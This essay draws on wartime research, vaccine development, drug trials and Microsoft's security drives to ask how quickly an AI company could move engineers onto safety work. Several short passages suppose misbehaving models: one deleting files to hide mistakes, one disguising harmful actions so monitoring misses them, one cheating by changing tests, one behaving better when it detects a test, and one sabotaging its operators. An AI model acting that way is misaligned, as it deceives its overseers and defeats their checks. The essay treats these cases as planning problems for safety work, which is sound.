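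Florey's hosts sent him to a US Department of Agriculture laboratory experienced in growing mould at high yield. He also met A. N. Richards, who led the medical side of Bush's office and promised to do everything possible to speed up production. In late 1941 the office brought the government laboratory together with four reluctant drug companies, Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. The laboratory was to look for ways to get more penicillin from the mould, and the companies were to work out how to manufacture it.

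At this stage the companies paid for their own work, with little hope of a valuable patent because penicillin was a known substance. The office helped by passing information between them, showing them evidence that the drug worked, and obtaining waivers so that their cooperation would not break competition law. It also organised the clinical trials, in which hospitals received free penicillin in return for detailed reports on more than 10,000 patients. Another wartime agency, the War Production Board, later supplied materials, expertise and some money for large factories, and eventually recruited 20 firms.

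Treating one patient took about a million units of penicillin. By Gross and Sampat's figures, monthly output was enough for about 10 patients in 1941, 40 in 1942 and 425 in 1943. It was enough for 117,500 by June 1944 and nearly 650,000 a year later. Gross and Sampat write that there was enough for the troops and for civilians by 1943, but 1944 is much more plausible given their figures. Mass supply therefore came about three years after Florey's visit, and most of the growth up to then came in the last year.

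The programme would have seemed to be failing for its first two years if judged by the number of patients it could treat. An AI company's safety project could also seem to be failing if it needs new tools and data before it produces anything. This makes it hard to decide when to give up, because a project about to succeed can look much like one that never will.

### Laboratories that had lost their mission

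Britain founded its Atomic Energy Research Establishment at Harwell in 1946. By the 1960s it had met many of its original aims, and other sites were taking over much of the pioneering nuclear work. Harwell had to find a major new mission or shrink considerably, according to *Walter C. Marshall*, a memorial of the physicist who led the change of mission (Fishlock and Roberts, 2019). Harold Wilson's Labour government wanted the public sector to serve its industrial goals (Churchill Archives Centre, 2025). A 1965 law allowed Harwell to work on subjects other than atomic energy.

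Marshall, who became deputy director in 1966 and director in 1968, was an energetic leader who knew that Harwell's old mission was ending. Yet he first asked for more of what Harwell already did, proposing two new research facilities that came out of his own research, one for strong magnetic fields and one for neutron beams. The Ministry of Technology could pay only for work aimed at industry, and it doubted that neutron research would be useful to industry for many years. Marshall set out to turn Harwell into a laboratory for industrial research only after the ministry refused.

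Harwell's knowledge of metals, ceramics, heat and materials testing was useful to industry, and many of its staff were used to solving technical problems to a deadline. But the laboratory was expensive, had never had to sell its research, and had few contacts among potential customers. Marshall told the project leaders that the final measure of success would be financial, and made them responsible for finding customers, which many of them turned out to be good at.

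Industrial work made up 39% of Harwell's programme by 1973 and 51% by 1976. Gummett and Gibbons (1978), in *Redeployment and diversification at Harwell*, counted staff instead and found that about half worked on the new mission by 1974. Total staff numbers were falling, so that share would have risen somewhat even without new industrial work. By either measure, redirecting half the laboratory took seven to nine years. The change continued for decades, according to the British government's *Harwell celebrates 75 years*.

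The United States faced a larger version of the problem when the Cold War ended. Its three nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, together spent $3.4 billion a year and employed more than 24,000 people. In *Defense Conversion* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined whether the country could put their skills to civilian use. The laboratories' old mission had shrunk, but defence still accounted for 60% of government spending on research and development, and the Office expected it to remain the largest part. The report's chapter on the laboratories discusses a move to "dual use" technology, which serves both military and civilian purposes. That is a more modest change than Harwell's.

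Rules written for the old purpose also slowed the turn back. Critics had spent years asking the government to change purchasing rules that discouraged commercial companies from selling to the military, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that little had changed. An AI company's rules for approving a model's release or sharing its code could cause similar delays if it wrote them with products in mind.

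### Why the turn back took longer

Comparing two months at MIT with nine years at Harwell exaggerates how much slower Harwell was. In two months MIT produced one experimental device, while in nine years Harwell moved half of a large laboratory to other work. Harwell's first industrial project must have started much sooner than that. But the remaining difference is large, and there are several likely reasons for it.

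The most important difference is probably that the Radiation Laboratory was a new organisation rather than an existing laboratory that had to be redirected. It took people from many universities, and many of them were on leave from permanent jobs, so they risked little by joining. Harwell's scientists had to change their work for good, inside an organisation whose future was in doubt. The wartime scientists also had an effectively unlimited budget and military officers waiting for their results, while Harwell had a shrinking atomic programme and had to look for customers one at a time. Most of the wartime scientists also had friends or relatives in the armed forces, which motivated them more strongly than any government campaign for industrial competitiveness could.

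When the war ended, the Radiation Laboratory closed quickly, and its staff set about dismantling in five months what they had built in five years. So leaving a mission isn't always slow, but it was slow at Harwell and difficult at the weapons laboratories because those organisations were meant to last, and their staff and managers wanted them to survive.

An AI company could copy the wartime arrangement by lending engineers to a temporary safety unit and promising them their old jobs back. More people would probably volunteer, and they would start sooner. But the promise would also make it easy to close the unit as soon as the alarm had passed, even if the problem wasn't solved. A company that wants the change to last would need to make some of the posts permanent, and decide which ones before people start asking to go back.

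### The programmes that failed

People remember radar and penicillin because they worked, so anyone who judges crash programmes by the famous ones will overestimate how often they succeed. The office's contractors reported 7,910 inventions, but that number doesn't show how many were useful to soldiers.

While some companies were learning to grow penicillin from mould, the office also backed a failed attempt to make it chemically, with nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Scientists promised results within months, but the chemistry proved much harder than they expected, and the office closed the programme once the mould method had succeeded. The attempt may even have delayed the mould method, since companies hesitated to build factories that a chemical process might soon make obsolete. The knowledge gained did help chemists develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

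The malaria programme had a similar result. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The best of the new drugs, chloroquine, became a very important treatment, but only after the war. During the war, troops took atabrine, an older German drug that they had disliked for its side effects. Researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur more or less ordered soldiers to take it, and cases of malaria fell sharply. The programme's most useful wartime finding was that a drug the army already had was good enough. In an AI emergency, carefully testing an existing safeguard might also help more than developing a new one.

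The office expected some failures and planned for them. In May 1942 it was pursuing five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, because nobody knew which would work on a large scale, and the project's leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five. Researchers had dropped two by about mid-1943. Pursuing several methods costs far more than choosing one, but it loses less time if a method fails. An AI company could do the same with alignment methods if it had enough specialists to supervise each one, but specialists would probably run out before money or chips did.

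The US defence study *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) found that competition and poor communication among too many agencies held back German radar research. Germany had been ahead of the United States in radar between the wars and was under at least as much pressure once the war began, so urgency alone doesn't explain the American success. Bush's office also had people with the authority to choose between projects and tell one group what another had learned, although its divisions sometimes fought over projects too.

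Because of survivorship bias, the famous wartime cases can't show how often redirection works. They are better evidence that fast redirection is possible. But even the successes took one to three years to produce useful results, so they don't support expecting a company to solve a new alignment problem in weeks.

### Crash programmes against a mistaken threat

A programme can also succeed technically and still be a mistake. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German uranium research. Many scientists later joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get one first. In 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale bomb programme, partly because it would take too long to affect the war, but the American programme kept growing. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was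 no German bomb to deter, and resigned. No other scientist left the project for that reason.

Something similar happened with long-range missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American officials feared a "missile gap", and some intelligence estimates predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles within a few years. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four, while the Americans had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, a research organisation that advised the air force, later concluded that the analysts had worked with great dedication on the wrong problem and made the world more dangerous.

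Critics of such races argue that both programmes brought dangerous weapons into the world years earlier than necessary. The number of years is a guess, since nobody knows what the United States would have built without the fear of a rival. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time, because German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom and the Americans did not know what Hitler's government had decided. The fear of a missile gap is harder to excuse, because the US Army and Navy had doubted the high estimates from the start, although secrecy kept their doubts from spreading.

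Redirecting research to safety on a wrong premise would usually do less harm than redirecting it to weapons, since it would not leave a new weapon behind. But it could still waste time when time mattered most. If a company moved 500 people to work on deception because a model seemed to lie in a test, and the test turned out to be faulty, nobody might have been looking at a security hole that would let someone steal the model. Some alignment methods also make models more capable, so a mistaken programme could speed up the development it was meant to make safe.

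AI companies could easily copy one wartime precaution, outside review. When the wartime committee could not agree on whether atomic research was worth the money, it asked a group of physicists who were not deeply involved in the work to review it, and the physicists recommended a much stronger effort. That review assessed the research's military promise. A company would need outsiders to assess the danger as well, and to repeat this every few weeks, because people inside an emergency programme are usually too busy and too committed to ask whether the emergency is still real.

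## Why did some vaccine makers turn to COVID-19 within weeks?

In January 2020 BioNTech was a German biotechnology company that worked mainly on cancer and had never brought a product to market. By December people in Britain were receiving its COVID-19 vaccine. The commenter on the 2021 crunch-time post cited this speed to suggest that outsiders might help with AI safety. BioNTech resembles an AI company more closely than the Radiation Laboratory did, because it already had its own staff, investors and plans when the emergency began.

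### Ten months from decision to authorisation

Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence around 11 January 2020. On 24 January Uğur Şahin, BioNTech's chief executive, read an article about the outbreak in Wuhan and concluded that a pandemic was likely. He and Özlem Türeci, his wife and co-founder, decided over breakfast that day to start work on a vaccine, according to Medical Xpress' *From the lab to the jab* (2020). On 27 January Şahin told BioNTech's managers and teams to redirect all the company's resources to it. "All" was probably an exaggeration, since the exhibition website *Projekt Lightspeed*, which describes the meeting, also mentions specialised teams working on cancer treatments in parallel with the vaccine.

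BioNTech's own timeline, *Project Lightspeed*, shows that the first trial in people began on 23 April, 12 weeks after that meeting. BioNTech tested four versions of the vaccine, chose one, and on 27 July began a trial with up to 44,000 participants. The final results came on 18 November, and Britain authorised the vaccine two weeks later. The American company Moderna moved at a similar pace, as did the University of Oxford with the drug company AstraZeneca.

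| 2020 | BioNTech and Pfizer | Moderna | Oxford and AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial in people began | 23 April | 16 March | 23 April |
| Large trial began | 27 July | 27 July | late May |
| Reported efficacy | 95% | 94% | 70% |
| First authorisation in Britain or the US | 2 December | 18 December | 30 December |

BioNTech redirected its staff three days after the article that alarmed Şahin, and a regulator authorized its vaccine for public use a little over ten months after the article. The decision was quick partly because two founders could make it on their own. The head of an AI company might first have to persuade a board, large investors and the firms that supply its chips.

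### What the vaccine makers already had

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions a cell uses to make a protein. An mRNA vaccine contains the instructions for one harmless piece of a virus. The body's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To make a vaccine against a new virus, a company changes the instructions and keeps most of the manufacturing process.

Türeci and Şahin had studied mRNA as a cancer treatment since the 1990s, and BioNTech ran its first trial of an RNA treatment in 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of BioNTech*. When BioNTech switched from cancer to a virus, its scientists were still using mRNA to show the immune system a target. That made them more like the scientists from neighbouring fields, whose COVID-19 papers were better than those of scientists from distant fields.

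Vaccine makers also knew what to target. Coronaviruses use their spike protein to enter cells, and research on two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had shown that a vaccine should target it. Before the pandemic, American researchers had also found a way to hold the spike in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which helps the immune system make useful antibodies. BioNTech and Moderna both used this method. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design by 13 January, about two days after the sequence appeared. Oxford used a different technology, a harmless chimpanzee virus that carries the gene for the spike, and had already tried a MERS version in people.

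BioNTech also had a partner in Pfizer, one of the world's largest drug companies. The two had started work on a flu vaccine, and their researchers began sharing data on COVID-19 before the companies had signed commercial contracts, NZ Herald reported. American scientists had started their wartime projects in much the same way, on the basis of a letter.

Other parts of the work were new. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine, and BioNTech had to increase production about 100,000-fold. Between March and December it built a network that included its own factories, Pfizer's, and 20 sites belonging to other partners.

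An AI company would be in BioNTech's position if a method it already used could deal with the emergency. For example, if a model began deleting files to hide its mistakes, a company with a good system for monitoring its models could probably adapt it within days to catch this. But if the model had learned to make its harmful actions look like ordinary work, the system might miss them, and the company would have to invent a new method, which BioNTech didn't have to do in 2020.

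### How money and overlapping trials removed the waiting

A vaccine against a newly discovered disease normally takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and even the unusually quick Ebola vaccine took five, according to *Project Lightspeed*, a case study of BioNTech's research ethics (Leisinger and Schroeder, 2024). Companies spend much of this time waiting. They usually test a vaccine's safety in a small group, then its dose and the immune response in a larger one, and then test in thousands of people whether it prevents disease. Between phases, they study the results and decide whether the next phase is worth paying for. They often build factories late, and usually send regulators the evidence only once it is complete.

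In 2020 companies did many of these steps at the same time. BioNTech combined the first two trial phases, and later the second and third. It started sending data to the European regulator on 6 October and to the British one on 9 October, almost six weeks before the final results on 18 November. By then the British regulator had read much of the evidence, so it could decide in two weeks.

But companies couldn't shorten the main test. Some volunteers had to catch the virus in their ordinary lives before anyone could compare those given the vaccine with those given a dummy injection. This took nearly four months, and would have taken longer if the virus had been less common.

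If the steps overlap and an early one fails, the money spent on the later ones is wasted. Pfizer carried much of that risk for the BioNTech vaccine. It paid the development costs at first, and BioNTech was to repay half of them from sales. In July 2020 the US government ordered 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if the vaccine won authorisation and the companies delivered it. The order guaranteed a buyer but didn't protect Pfizer against scientific failure. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, a government unit set up in the spring of 2020, ordered vaccines from several makers before anyone knew which would work, including 40 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech (BioNTech, 2020).

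Moderna was much smaller than Pfizer and had no product on the market. The US government therefore paid for Moderna's trials as well as ordering doses, through Operation Warp Speed, its programme for COVID-19 vaccines and drugs. If the vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have lost most of the money. Zimmer (2021), in *The New York Times*, reported that the government spent $18.5 billion on vaccines and credited the strategy with at least five effective products.

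AI companies have no such buyer for alignment research. A company that moved its best engineers to safety would bear the cost itself, including any revenue it lost to rivals, and would have nothing new to sell even if the research succeeded. A government could share that cost, as the US government did for Moderna, but it would first have to decide what to pay for.

### The vaccines that failed

CureVac, another German company, had worked on mRNA for longer than BioNTech. Its first COVID-19 vaccine was found in 2021 to be only 48% effective, and the company withdrew it. CureVac had used unmodified mRNA, while BioNTech and Moderna used a chemically altered kind, and CureVac's vaccine was also tested against newer variants of the virus. Scientists still disagree about how much each of these differences mattered. CureVac and BioNTech were similarly prepared and turned to COVID-19 at about the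 same time, but only BioNTech produced a vaccine that people wanted.

Merck, one of the most experienced vaccine makers, announced its COVID-19 vaccine plans in May 2020 and abandoned both of its vaccines in January 2021 because the immune response was too weak. The University of Queensland stopped work on an apparently effective vaccine because it caused false positives on HIV tests. Oxford's vaccine succeeded, but it was hard to say how well it worked. Because of a measurement problem, some volunteers received a half dose first, and they seemed better protected than those who received two full doses.

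Governments could tolerate these failures because they had ordered several kinds of vaccine from different makers. A single AI company in an emergency would have fewer chances, and could not assume that its effort would succeed as BioNTech's did rather than fail as CureVac's did.

### Hundreds of drug trials and few answers

Research on drugs for COVID-19 started just as quickly but went much worse. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 trials of treatments or preventive measures in the first 100 days. Half of them planned to enrol 120 people or fewer, and 110 tested the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine by itself.

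Such trials are usually too small to be useful. In the trial that eventually showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduces deaths, 25.7% of hospital patients given ordinary care died within 28 days, against 22.9% of those also given the drug. With 50 patients in each group, that would be about 13 deaths against 11. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so a trial of that size would miss a treatment that saves many lives.

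PharmTech (2021) reported that Janet Woodcock, who led the US government's work on COVID-19 drugs, judged only 5% of more than 400 trials to be randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer. A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance so that the groups are comparable. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul-Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System, Woodcock Says* quotes her earlier estimate that about 6% of trial arms (groups that receive one particular treatment) would produce usable data.

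Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, found a much higher figure. They studied 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020 and checked whether each one avoided repeating an earlier trial, had a good design and could recruit its patients. Of the 194 trials they could assess on all three points, 58 (29.9%) passed. But a trial could meet its recruitment target and still be too small, since half of the trials aimed for 180 people or fewer. Woodcock's figure is therefore closer to the share that could have changed what doctors did.

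The study was also too strict in requiring trials to be double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving the drug. Of the larger trials, 95% were randomised but fewer than half were double-blind. The most useful drug trial of the pandemic, which found the benefit of dexamethasone, would also have failed this requirement because it was not blinded.

Some of the waste came from scientists who had a reasonable idea but nowhere to test it. Charles Mobbs, a neuroscientist in New York, spent weeks arranging a trial of an antipsychotic drug that had stopped the virus from multiplying in the laboratory. By the time the trial was ready, the first wave had passed and the hospital had too few patients. The United States had national networks of hospitals that could have found more patients, Zimmer reported, but they were not open to trials of this kind. Other trials continued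 after they had lost their purpose. In January 2021, months after large trials had found hydroxychloroquine useless, 179 trials were still giving it or a closely related drug to at least some of their patients.

### One simple trial in 176 hospitals

Britain did better with a trial called RECOVERY (Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy). Researchers at Oxford wrote its plan in two days and enrolled the first patient nine days after their first meeting, according to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*. They adapted the design from a 1988 trial of heart-attack treatments. Patients received ordinary care, either alone or with one of several existing drugs, and the researchers could add or drop a drug without starting a new trial. They made the ordinary-care group twice as large as each drug group because every drug would be compared with it.

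They gave hospitals as little work as possible. The main outcome was whether a patient died within 28 days, and assigning a patient to a treatment took about five minutes. The first version of the plan was 22 pages. Even the later version was less than a tenth the length of the plan for an American trial of the drug remdesivir, BioPharma Dive reported. Hospitals with little research experience became some of the best recruiters.

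The people who ran RECOVERY had also changed subject. Two Oxford trial units, one of which normally studied pregnancy, birth and newborn babies, dropped their other work. According to Oxford Population Health, three software developers built the main computer systems in 72 hours, a job that would normally take months. The developers and their colleagues didn't need to know much about viruses, because they already ran large trials. One of the leaders warned that they couldn't keep working around the clock, but by then the trial was under way.

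The RECOVERY trial began recruiting on 19 March 2020, and by 8 June it had enrolled 11,303 patients in 176 hospitals. Its dexamethasone result came on 16 June, less than three months after recruitment began, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. Dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. The trial also found that hydroxychloroquine didn't help.

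RECOVERY's speed depended on things that existed before the pandemic, including a national health service and a network of research nurses in its hospitals. Britain's chief medical officers also asked doctors, where possible, to give unproven treatments only within a trial. That request kept patients from being spread across many small studies.

If an AI company moved 500 engineers to alignment research, they could easily repeat the American mistake. A hundred small teams might each test a favourite method on a different model with a different measure, and nobody could tell which method was best. The company could instead give every team the same model, the same test and the same untreated model for comparison. This would be easy to organise because all the teams would work for one employer. Choosing the test would be much harder, because alignment has no outcome as clear as death within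 28 days.

### What other research gave way

In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, Riccaboni and Verginer (2022) measured how far the life sciences turned towards the pandemic. They studied 3.6 million papers published in 2019 and 2020 and sorted about 28,000 medical topics by how often papers on each one also dealt with COVID-19. For example, 96% of the 2020 papers on loss of taste also dealt with it. They compared topics closely related to COVID-19 with unrelated ones before and after January 2020. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without the pandemic, as they had in 2019.

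The topics most closely related to COVID-19 had about 6.5 times as many papers as they would have had if they had followed the trend of unrelated topics. The number of papers on unrelated topics fell by 10–12%, and the number of clinical trial papers on those topics fell by 24%. Much of the money for COVID-19 research seems to have come from grants that scientists already had, since many of the new papers listed grants from before 2019. Scientists could start quickly because they didn't have to wait for a new grant.

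Some of this shift was in publishing rather than in research. Journals rushed COVID-19 papers into print, so papers on other subjects may just have been delayed. Closed laboratories and overloaded hospitals would have reduced other research even if nobody had changed subject. In a preprint of the study, Riccaboni and Verginer (2021) found that output on unrelated topics, weighted by journal standing, returned to its earlier level after a dip in May 2020. Trial papers on unrelated topics had not recovered by the end of the year, so the harm to clinical research was probably real.

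A company that redirected its research to safety in an AI emergency would be cutting capabilities research on purpose. The worry is that other safety work, such as security, could also shrink, because managers might take people from teams that already know the model and the tools. The company could avoid this by deciding early which safety teams must stay where they are.

### A target, a test and a regulator

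Vaccine makers knew in January 2020 which protein to target. Alignment researchers have a similar target when they can reproduce a failure. If a model cheats on programming tasks by changing the tests, engineers can collect examples, change the training and see whether the cheating stops. Researchers have no such target if they suspect that a model has harmful aims but have never seen it act on them. A target can also change. The coronavirus produced new variants within a year, and an AI company may replace its model sooner, so a remedy for one model might not work on the next.

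Vaccine makers also had a test that nearly everyone accepted. In the BioNTech trial, 170 people fell ill with COVID-19, of whom 162 had received a placebo and 8 the vaccine. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or about 95%. This calculation requires a fair number of people to fall ill. Alignment researchers can't wait for many AI catastrophes to measure protection against them, so they have to study milder failures and hope that the results also apply to catastrophes. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, a problem that vaccine makers did not face.

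Finally, regulators decided whether a vaccine was safe enough to sell, and companies knew roughly what evidence the regulators wanted. AI companies mostly judge their own models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of the strongest models before and after release, but it doesn't license them. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to wait for approval. Authorisation also gave vaccine makers a clear end point. An AI company would have to decide for itself when its models were safe enough to return to normal work, while losing money every week.

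Alignment researchers have a large advantage over vaccine developers because they can run experiments much faster. They can copy a model, change one thing and compare the two versions on thousands of tasks overnight, without volunteers or factories. But this also leaves less waiting time to cut. Governments sped up vaccine development by paying companies to carry out familiar steps in parallel. The slow part of alignment research is often working out what to do, and extra money helps less with that.

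The vaccine makers, like the radar scientists, are therefore a good precedent for safety work with a clear measure of success. For alignment problems that nobody can yet measure, they are evidence that a company can redirect its staff in days, but not that it would solve those problems by the end of the year.

### What became of Britain's AI taskforce

Britain tried to apply the vaccine model directly to AI. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, later known as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million in funding. Foundation models are large AI systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The taskforce was originally meant to speed up Britain's own ability to build and use these models, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. In June the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth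 to lead the taskforce and gave it a central role in AI safety research. The government promised it the same agility and delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, according to its *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

This redirection was fast, but the body being redirected had hardly started work. The new taskforce also had a different job from the Vaccine Taskforce it was modelled on, which could choose between companies already developing vaccines and buy from several of them. No company was selling a solution to alignment, so the AI taskforce recruited researchers and built tests for other developers' AI models.

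After the world's first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says the change broadened the institute's mandate but kept its original work on testing the strongest models.

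In July 2026 Britain created another AI Taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic. Markson (2026) reported in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* that the Cabinet Office had again named the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. The new taskforce is meant to transform public services and promote economic growth, which is closer to the first AI taskforce's purpose in April 2023 than to the safety research that taskforce took on two months later.

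## What happened when large companies moved engineers onto safety work?

In February 2002, Microsoft stopped developing Windows and had its programmers look for security holes in code they had already written. An AI company would ask much the same of its engineers in an emergency, whereas the vaccine makers moved their staff from one product to another. Microsoft began a second, much larger security drive in 2023, after Chinese hackers had broken into the email of senior American officials.

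### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2001 several worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread through security holes in Microsoft's software. Code Red infected more than 300,000 machines in two weeks, and Nimda followed later that year. In December Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, spent two hours explaining such holes to Bill Gates, the company's chairman, and left him a copy of a new handbook, *Writing Secure Code*. Gates had read it by the following Monday, Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022).

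On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo that put security ahead of new features. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, called this the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top. The Register, a technology news site, suspected it was a public relations exercise. It pointed out that Microsoft had stopped its email program, Outlook, from automatically running malicious attachments only after years of embarrassment.

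The halt began within weeks. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* summarises early reports of the plan, under which 7,000 programmers would stop work for February. The programmers started with training, and Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security* reports that Microsoft filled a 950-seat room twice a day for five days. They learned to work out how an attacker might get in, review code for known kinds of mistake, and attack their own software. Then they went through the existing Windows code.

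Microsoft planned to spend 30 days on its security push, but the work took nearly twice as long. *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) reported that the company had interrupted the work of more than 8,500 engineers at a cost of at least $100 million. David Thompson, a Microsoft vice president, told a conference that close to 5,000 people on the server version of Windows spent February and March on security, and that this alone cost $100 million in working hours and delayed product schedules (remarks carried by NTCompatible). That comes to about $20,000 per person for two months, roughly what a programmer's pay and overheads might have cost, so the figure probably leaves out sales lost through the delay.

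These programmers already knew Windows and only had to learn a new way of reading its code, which a short course could teach. Some AI safety work is similar, such as checking old reinforcement learning tasks for loopholes. But Microsoft's estimate was still off by a factor of almost two, even though the method was known and its own staff had written the software.

### Did Windows become safer?

The early numbers don't show whether the effort made Microsoft's software more secure. Microsoft issued 100 security bulletins in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). The rise in 2002 could mean that Windows had become less secure, or that thousands of people had looked for holes and found some. Microsoft also decided which holes deserved a bulletin. No worm as damaging as Code Red appeared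 in 2002, but that could have been luck.

In January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes. It exploited a hole in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, but many customers had not installed it. An AI company would face a similar problem if it corrected its next model while customers went on using the old one, or if it had published the old model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone can copy and keep.

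New products were also slow to reach customers. In January 2003, when *Gates Memo* reported on the drive's first year, the server software whose development Microsoft had halted was still three months from its planned launch. Its buyers therefore waited more than a year to benefit from two months' work.

The long-term results were better. In 2004 Microsoft made the lessons of the drive permanent in the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps that its teams had to follow when writing software. Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reported that, ten years after the memo, security experts inside and outside the company agreed that Windows had become much harder to break into. This improvement can't be credited to the two-month halt alone, since it followed a decade of further work. After flaws turned up in Windows Vista, released years later, *What security push?*,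 a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, questioned what the halt had achieved.

The CERIAS post also cites a Microsoft employee's unconfirmed estimate that dealing with one major flaw often cost close to $1 million. If the estimate was right, the halt would have paid for itself by preventing about 100 such flaws. Microsoft could therefore see security work as a way to save money as well as a duty. An AI company might make the same calculation about failures that annoy customers, but probably not about a failure that hasn't happened and might never happen.

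### The second drive

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that analysts link to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to create digital passes that prove who a user is. The key and a flaw in Microsoft's systems let the hackers make passes to almost any account on the email service.

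The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and outside experts who study major attacks, investigated. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the board concluded that the break-in was preventable. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but put this off. Microsoft also failed to notice the theft. The State Department noticed it, using an alert it had built on a log of who opened which mailbox. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium service.

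When Microsoft understood on 26 June that someone was forging passes, its staff worked through the night, and by the end of the next day they were confident that the hackers had a stolen key. The company gave the case its highest level of urgency, drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, and assigned a team to each. Nine months later it still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. In the meantime it had published a likely cause that turned out to be wrong, and it corrected the statement only after the Board asked about it repeatedly.

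An AI company could easily be in the same position. If a model sabotaged its operators' work, the company could assign 46 teams to 46 possible causes by the next morning. Nine months later, it might still not know the cause but be under pressure to announce that it had found it.

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. In January 2024 it disclosed another break-in, by the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, which had reached sensitive company email and source code. Two months later the Board judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and advised its leaders to consider putting new features second across its cloud products until security had improved substantially. In May 2024 chief executive Satya Nadella made security the company's first priority in a memo to staff, *Prioritizing security above all else*. Microsoft also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to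 meeting security plans and milestones. Executives could meet these even in a year with a serious break-in, although the headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft is tying executive pay to security performance* suggested that nobody would get a bonus if hackers broke in.

By April 2025 the initiative had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or 374,000 engineer-months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That was already about 22 times the labour used in the 2002 halt, which took about 17,000 engineer-months if 8,500 people each worked for two months. The 2025 figure is Microsoft's own estimate and probably includes security work that its engineers would have done anyway.

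Unlike in 2002, Microsoft kept developing its main products. For this reason, *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a critic's article on the news site Thurrott, rejected the company's claim to the largest security engineering effort in history, though it found Microsoft sincere about improving. A company can hardly stop all development for two and a half years, so a halt isn't necessarily the better test of effort. But engineers who still have features to deliver can more easily postpone the security work.

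The initiative was still unfinished in 2026. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), login methods that resist phishing (the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites) now cover 99.97% of the company's combinations of user and device. Microsoft has also removed 1.4 million unused apps, and more than 99% of full-time employees have completed compulsory training. The company has built a system of several AI agents that looks for weaknesses arising from a combination of code, settings and access rights, and its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings.

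Outsiders can't tell from these figures how many break-ins the precautions have prevented. The precautions are still useful, because attackers can't get in through an unused app that Microsoft has removed.

### Why one drive was not enough

The Board thought Microsoft had "drifted away" from the priorities Gates set in 2002, GeekWire reported. The simplest explanation is that attention to security fades because customers notice new features every year but notice good security mostly when it fails. Duo, a security company's news service, pointed out that Microsoft had overhauled its security organisation more than once in two decades, which suggests that no overhaul had kept security a top priority for long.

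The problem had also changed. In 2002 Microsoft taught programmers to write safer code for a product that customers ran on their own computers. By 2023 it was running email for governments on its own machines, and the hackers relied partly on a key that it should have retired. A programmer could follow every step of the Security Development Lifecycle without asking who was responsible for old keys. The training an AI company gives its engineers on today's models could become outdated much faster, since agents would replace chatbots as its main product in far less than 20 years.

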